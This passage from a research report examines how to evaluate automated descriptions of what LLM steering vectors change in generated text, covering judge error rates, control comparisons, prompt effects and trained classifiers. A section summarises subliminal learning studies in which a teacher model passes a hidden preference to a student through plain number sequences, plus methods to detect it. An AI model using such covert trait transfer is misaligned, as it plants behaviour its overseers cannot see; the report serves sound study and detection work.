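Suppose instead that no text in either set sounds uncertain, but the steering is strong enough to make the steered text less fluent. The judge mistakes some broken sentences for hesitation, and wrongly labels 5% of unsteered texts and 12% of steered ones as uncertain. These invented rates produce a seven-point difference, although the true difference is zero. With about 245 texts per side, the difference would be significant in a single test 80% of the time. Holding out prompts doesn't help, because the judge makes the same error on new prompts, and a larger sample only makes the wrong result look more certain.

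If the judge's error rates differ between steered and unsteered texts, the measured effect can point in the wrong direction. Suppose steering lowers the true share of uncertain texts from 10% to 5%, and the judge detects 80% of the uncertain texts in both sets. If it also wrongly labels 5% of the other texts as uncertain without steering and 12% with steering, the observed share rises from 12.5% to 15.4%.

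Fiedler found something similar when comparing two ordinary models. On a set of maths questions, one model was actually 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the other, but it appeared 4.6 points less accurate when Mistral Large judged the answers. On biology questions, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's. If a judge's errors depend this much on which model wrote an answer, they could plausibly depend on steering too.

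When the error rates are known, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with no uncertain texts, the specificity is 95% for unsteered text and 88% for steered text. Correcting each set with its own specificity gives a true rate of 0 in both. But if the 95% measured on unsteered text is used for both, the corrected steered rate is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%, so the correction increases the false difference from 7 to 9.3 percentage points. The correction also fails when a judge with low sensitivity detects the trait in none of the texts, because no reweighting of zero detections can recover how common the trait is (*Catching One in Five*, 2026).

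### Comparing unsteered text with unsteered text

The most complete check is to run the whole procedure on two unsteered sets from the same prompts, as if one of them were steered. With a false discovery rate of 5%, at most about one such run in 20 should produce any accepted descriptions. Chance alone would lead to acceptances in three or more of ten runs only about 1% of the time. More likely causes of such a result are that the test treats several answers to one prompt as independent, or that the judge's input reveals which set is which. The rejected candidates also show what the proposer tends to write when there is no difference to find.

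Pope and colleagues' unlearning test on Persona prompts comes close to this check, but the two models weren't identical. The rejected descriptions had an average AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

A procedure that rejects everything would also do well on this check, so procedures should also be tested on whether they can find a known difference. *What's the Difference?* (2025) builds such tests by sampling texts twice from one prompt and altering them by a fixed rule, such as changing the gender of pronouns. Any systematic difference must come from the alteration.

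Comparing two unsteered sets can't reveal the false seven-point difference, because both are fluent. To reveal it, one set has to have lost about as much fluency as the steered text. The random-vector control can provide such a set if its strength is chosen to match.

### Other checks

| Check | How it exposes an error |
|---|---|
| Judge each pair in both orders | If the verdict changes, it depended on position. |
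| Hide which texts are steered, then repeat some judgments with false labels | If the scores follow the labels, the judge is relying on them. |
| Shuffle the descriptions between vectors | If descriptions of other vectors pass just as often, the judge is reacting to something that steered texts have in common. |
| Use a judge from another model family | If a description passes with only one judge, it may depend on that judge's habits. |
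| Count countable traits with code | If the count and the judge's rate differ much more for steered text, the judge's errors are unequal. |
| Have people rate some texts from each set without knowing which is which | Their ratings give a separate sensitivity and specificity for each set. |

Hiding the labels, as Kempf and colleagues also did, works only if the texts don't give themselves away, and badly damaged text does.

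Simple counts work for more traits than one might expect. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a judge from a different family than the steered models labelled refusals. Its agreement (kappa) was 0.68 and 0.70 with a regular expression, which is a fixed search pattern, and 0.72 and 0.76 with a separate classifier. Macocco and colleagues found that the share of distinct words in a text tracks the judge's fluency scores more closely than perplexity (the usual measure of how predictable a text is) does. Repetition lowers this share, so comparing it between the two sets of text is a quick way to check whether unequal fluency might be a problem.

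Of the checks in the table, only human ratings measure the judge's error rates directly for any trait, but rating a small subset of texts will reveal only large errors. If each set has 100 texts that lack the trait and the judge's false-positive rates are 5% and 12%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 15 points. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would again take about 245 texts per set. People also have to rate texts separately for each description, because a judge that recognises submarines reliably may be poor at recognising sarcasm.

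### What happens when the judge changes

Pope and colleagues used Qwen3-Next 80B as their main judge and had two other models judge the same descriptions. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over the three prompt collections, which had a mean of about 67 descriptions each.

| Change to the model | Qwen3-Next 80B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
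| Distillation | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Unlearning | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three judges ranked the changes in the same order, so the conclusion that distillation changed the model most doesn't depend on the judge, but which descriptions were accepted does. For knowledge editing, the main judge accepted about twice as many descriptions as either alternative. For distillation and knowledge editing, the AUCs from different judges mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.9. But only between a third and four fifths of the descriptions in the main judge's top fifth were also in an alternative's top fifth. For unlearning, where there was little to find, the correlations fell as low as 0.24. Judges may well agree as poorly on descriptions of a weak steering vector.

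The choice of judge also affects ratings of steered text. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and found a noticeable gap in their ratings of text quality.

Asking one judge several times does not replace asking a second judge. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five answers from a small Qwen3 model, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model mostly repeated its errors. Panels of different models also improved accuracy less than they would have if their errors had been independent. Agreement between two judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if both misread damaged text in the same way.

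Pope and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade whether descriptions named the planted persona, and compared its grades with human ratings. Two of the researchers rated 60 descriptions. They agreed with each other on 77% of them (kappa 0.55), and with the grader on 83% and 77% (kappa 0.67 and 0.53). The grader was therefore about as reliable as a second person. But all three agreed on only 41 of the 60, so the finding that 65% of contexts revealed the persona depends partly on how strictly one defines a match. The comparison doesn't show how well the judge scored the texts themselves.

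### How much the rest of the pipeline matters

Even with a fixed judge, other choices can change the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied automated interpretability scores, which rate how well a description predicts where a sparse autoencoder feature is active. They kept the scoring model fixed and varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, for all four scores and both models tested. In one case, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

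Average scores were fairly stable, so they did not show most of the variation in individual features' scores. For three of the four scores, the ten best features from one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as they would by chance. The score closest to the judging task in this report is based on asking a model which passages activate a feature. Stable differences between features accounted for 82% of the variation in this score for one model and 93% for the other when the researchers reworded the descriptions, but only 18% and 7% when they drew new examples.

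These experiments tested descriptions of what activates a feature, so the percentages may not apply to steered text. The results are still a good reason to repeat the whole procedure with newly generated samples before claiming that one vector is easier to describe than another. Rewording the description and scoring it on the same samples would miss the largest source of variation.

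## Effects that sampled text shows weakly or not at all

Even a proposer and a judge that made no mistakes could miss what a vector does. The prompts may not elicit the effect, opposite effects on different prompts may cancel out, or a side effect may be so obvious that it hides the intended one. The texts may also differ in a way that no reader would notice. When nearly every description fails the test, as in Pope and colleagues' unlearning experiment, the failures don't show which of these problems caused them.

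### Prompts that never elicit the effect

Neither of Kempf and colleagues' pipelines detected that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumes the user is a woman. Both instead reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself. The pair-by-pair pipeline's statement about shorter answers applied to 83% of held-out prompts and correctly identified the model in 97% of those cases. The difference in length was real, but it was a side effect of the training.

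The training had worked, since the model assumed a female user on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" To find out why the pipelines missed this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal an assumption about the user's gender. Only 57 prompts scored at least 4 out of 5. The researchers generated 200 answers to each of these from each model, and a judge marked the answers that assumed a female user. Both models did so in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A repeat with 513 prompts, selected from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

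One of the prompts asked for a travel-guide article on staying safe in Morocco. The fine-tuned model assumed a female reader in only 30% of its answers, for example with advice beginning "As a woman, be especially mindful of how you dress". The judge was also inconsistent. It classified one article as assuming a female reader and another as neutral, although both gave almost the same advice about modest clothing, "especially for women". Even if a proposer had guessed the assumption, the test might not have confirmed it.

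When only a few prompts are suited to showing an effect, the others dilute it severely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector raises a trait from 5% to 50% on 57 of 1,000 prompts and that the trait never appears on the others. Across all 1,000 prompts, the rate rises only from 0.3% to 2.9%. Confirming that rise takes about 360 texts with steering and 360 without, compared with about 12 of each on the suitable prompts alone. In a batch of 20 steered texts, an average of about 0.6 would show the trait, so the proposer would have almost nothing to notice.

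The remedy is to write prompts for the suspected effect, which Kempf and colleagues suggest but didn't test. Their 513 prompts show that a relevant subject isn't enough to reveal the effect. The wedding question probably works better because a useful answer depends on the user's gender, whereas a travel article can address men and women at once.

An investigator may not suspect any particular effect from an unknown vector, so the prompts have to cover many situations. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing, and borderline harmful requests. "Book me a flight" can show whether a vector makes the model ask for missing details, and an angry message about a crashing app can show whether it makes the model more or less empathetic. All six sets could still miss an effect with a rare trigger,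 such as one particular name.

### Effects that reverse from one prompt to another

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how a vector's effect varies between inputs. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single behaviour or attitude, on a Llama and a Qwen model. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model favoured the answer that shows the behaviour. If the vector works as intended, this preference rises with strength.

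In every set, steering raised the preference on some questions and lowered it on others. Some sets had two distinct clusters of questions, and in several sets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Braun and colleagues found reversals on about a third of questions overall, with rates from 3% to 50% depending on the set. Both studies measured the scores of answer tokens, so reversals may be more or less common in open-ended writing.

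This invented example shows how a reversal affects a description such as "contains a joke". Half of the prompts are requests for advice and half are requests for a story.

| Prompts | Unsteered texts with a joke | Steered texts with a joke | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| advice | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| stories | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| all | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Across all prompts, *V* is 0 and the AUC is 0.5, and generating more texts won't change that. The 65% rule in Kempf and colleagues' pair-by-pair pipeline would also discard a cluster of differences about jokes, because about half of them would point in each direction. However, within each group, about 90 texts per side are enough to detect the difference with 80% power.

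Effects that partly cancel also take more texts to detect. If the vector adds 20 points on two thirds of the prompts and subtracts 20 on the rest, the average effect is just under 7 points. Confirming it takes about nine times as many texts as confirming a consistent effect of 20 points.

The remedy is to describe each group of prompts separately, as Pope and colleagues do. Subject is the obvious way to group prompts, but form may matter too. Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect often depended on whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No", or option A or B, even though they had balanced these in the examples used to build the vector. This explained much of the variation for some sets of questions and very little for others. For open-ended prompts, separating questions from instructions, or short requests from long ones, may help.

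If no grouping of the prompts is obvious, a reversal can still show up in how much the difference between steered and unsteered joke rates varies across prompts. With ten steered and ten unsteered texts per prompt and a joke rate of 40%, this difference has a standard deviation of about 22 points from chance alone. The reversal in the table raises it to about 29. An experimenter can then sort the prompts by whether jokes became more or less common and use a language model to identify what the prompts in each group have in common. Checking the proposed pattern requires new texts, because sorting by the sign of the difference produces two opposite groups even when the vector does nothing.

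Apparent differences between groups of prompts often fail to repeat. Ong and colleagues measured each effect in each of their six prompt sets and compared the results from two halves of the prompts. For the smallest model, the two halves correlated at 0.66. The correlation fell to 0.28 when they subtracted each effect's average over all six sets, leaving only what was specific to each set. Each group's description therefore needs its own test on held-out samples.

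Someone who has the examples used to build the vector can check for a risk of reversals before generating any text. Braun and colleagues found that reversals were rarer when the activation differences for individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. If the differences point in many directions, it makes sense to plan for separate descriptions from the start.

### Side effects that hide the intended effect

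Ong and colleagues measured side effects across 67 behaviours, and some were large. Steering the smallest model to explain policies more clearly raised its score for taking initiative by 1.09 points on a four-point scale. A proposer could therefore write about initiative and never mention policies, though the results don't show how often a side effect exceeds the intended effect.

Many side effects also follow the same pattern. A single contrast between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variance in the table of effects. Vectors built for different purposes made the model explain more, give more examples and take more initiative, or do less of all three. An accurate description of many vectors might therefore begin with "gives more detailed answers", which does little to distinguish them. Cutting the texts to equal length wouldn't solve this, because answer length accounted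 for at most 19% of the effects. But roughly half of the significant side effects stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed this contrast from the data.

An obvious difference can also outrank a more important one, as when shorter answers outranked harmful advice in Kempf and colleagues' comparison of the Qwen models. A researcher can address this by removing each difference after describing it and then comparing the texts again, much as VibeCheck does in its extra rounds. If the first description is about length, the next round can use only pairs of answers that are both long or both short.

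The same sorting shows whether a new description adds anything. In this invented example, 80% of steered texts and 30% of unsteered texts are long. Each cell gives the steered rate first.

| Description | Long texts | Short texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives an example | 50% and 50% | 10% and 10% | 42% and 22% |
| treats the reader as a beginner | 30% and 15% | 30% and 15% | 30% and 15% |

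"Gives an example" has a larger overall difference than "Treats the reader as a beginner", 20 points against 15, but its 20-point difference disappears among texts of similar length. Length doesn't explain the difference for "Treats the reader as a beginner".

The comparison only shows whether one description adds information to another. It doesn't prove that the examples are merely a by-product of length, because the vector may lengthen answers by adding examples. It can also mislead if the long unsteered texts come mostly from prompts that call for long answers, so it's best to compare texts from the same prompt where possible.

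An alternative is to replace the unsteered texts with texts steered by a different vector that also makes answers more detailed. The shared effect then largely cancels out, so the proposer has to describe what is particular to each vector. Ong and colleagues cite a study in which making steering vectors perpendicular to one another didn't stop them from interfering, so changing the vector itself may not remove the shared effect, though it seems more direct. It would also create a different vector, with its own effects to describe.

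### Differences that readers don't recognise

Research on subliminal learning shows that text can contain information about a trait without any visible sign of it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They remove any answer that isn't a plain list, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

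van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated this with number sequences and chess moves. One Qwen student learned from a teacher with an instruction to love Donald Trump, and mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers. A student that learned from an ordinary model did so in about 0.06%. The effect varied widely between traits, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost none. For a teacher that loved pandas, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell its number sequences from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, yet students still picked up the preference for pandas.

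Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, gave teachers steering vectors instead of written instructions. Students trained on a steered teacher's number sequences learned the vector, even when it was random, in that their activations shifted in its direction and they predicted steered sequences better than the original model did. *Subliminal Steering* adds that subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations generally shifts the student's activations the opposite way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also found that steering vectors work well for giving teachers a preference for an animal.

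Blank and colleagues found that the student's ordinary writing showed a trait only if steering with the vector also produced that trait effectively. The student generally had to be the same model as the teacher for transfer to work. The researchers also needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The vector transferred most reliably when they trained only a small add-on to the weights.

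A language model given the numbers may do no better than a person. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the teacher's instruction from its number sequences. In one approach, GPT-5.4 mini was given examples of the data and proposed instructions over many rounds, with feedback on how well each one predicted the numbers. It didn't name the right animal in any of 20 runs. For a teacher told to love cats, one proposal was "a strict numeric puzzle solver".

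Their own method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It works in three steps:

1. It replaces the system prompt with a list of adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the numbers well, without changing the model's weights.
2. It asks the same model to state this "soft prompt" in words.
3. It builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

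For the cat data, SALVE produced an instruction about an assistant with "a profound love for cats". This puts the difference into words, but it describes the instruction used to generate the numbers. A judge couldn't check "loves cats" against a list of numbers, so the description would fail the usual test.

SALVE did much worse when the teacher had a steering vector instead of an instruction, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, one candidate wording named the animal, but SALVE selected a different one that fitted the data better. Hu and colleagues suggest that a prompt can express less than a direct change to the model, so the wording leaves out some of the effect.

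Number sequences are an extreme case, and anyone who has the vector can ask the steered model about animals. Someone who has only the data that a teacher wrote needs another approach. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes copies of a model on several datasets from one teacher, looks for a weight change consistent across all of them, and amplifies it until the model mentions its favourite animal in answers to unrelated prompts. The method always returns some direction, so users of the method still have to check whether amplifying it changes the model's behaviour.

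In ordinary prose, the differences readers miss are probably more mundane, such as sentence rhythm or how often common words appear.

### Comparing descriptions with a trained classifier

A trained classifier can show that a difference exists even if nobody has described it. The experimenter trains it on steered and unsteered texts from some prompts, then measures its AUC on texts from other prompts. If the classifier reaches 0.90 and the best description reaches 0.60 on the same texts, the description misses much of the difference. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison on steered text, so this conclusion is an inference from what the two numbers measure.

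It is fairer to compare the classifier with all the accepted descriptions together. A second, simpler classifier can combine the judge's scores for them, as in VibeCheck. If those scores were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, about 26 descriptions with an AUC of 0.60 each would reach 0.90 when combined. The gap may therefore come from one large difference that the proposer missed or from dozens of small ones.

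The classifier may also be relying on something trivial, such as a stray symbol at the end of every steered text. Retraining it on texts of equal length, without their final words, is a quick check. A classifier trained to tell apart two unsteered sets should score about 0.5 on new prompts, and a higher score means something other than the vector differs between the sets.

A gap can appear even when the effect can be put into words. Suppose a vector shortens the model's sentences. The judge may label nearly all texts in both sets as having short sentences, so the description scores 0.60, while a few lines of code that compute average sentence length score 0.90. The description is right, but the yes-or-no judgment discards most of the information about sentence length. Changing one part of the procedure at a time can help find the cause of a gap.

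| Possible cause of the gap | What to try |
|---|---|
| The proposer overlooked the difference. | Use a stronger proposer and show it the texts that the classifier finds easiest to tell apart. |
| The samples contained too few examples. | Generate more texts and tally the differences over all of them. |
| The wording is too vague. | Replace it with a narrower statement or something that code can count. |
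| The judge misreads the texts. | Compare its answers with human ratings. |

If the gap remains after all of this, the difference is probably hard to describe, but a better method might still describe it. In the number experiments of Hu and colleagues, seven other methods failed to name the animal in every run.

A classifier that scores near 0.5 doesn't prove that there is no difference either, as the panda sequences show. Anyone who has the vector can calculate a stronger measure without training anything:

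*L* = log *P*steered(text | prompt) − log *P*(text | prompt)

*L* measures how much more likely the steered model is to write the text than the unsteered one. If the texts were sampled from these same probabilities, a standard result in statistics shows that no other score based on the prompt and the text can better separate steered from unsteered texts. The AUC of *L* is therefore an upper limit on the AUC of the classifier and of every description.

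If *L* scores close to 0.5, the vector hardly changes the text on these prompts, and the experimenter needs different prompts or a higher strength. If *L* scores high but the classifier doesn't, the difference may be like the one in the number sequences, which is detectable from the model's own probabilities but not with a simple classifier. If both score high but the descriptions don't, the descriptions have missed a pattern that holds across prompts, so another round with the proposer is worthwhile.
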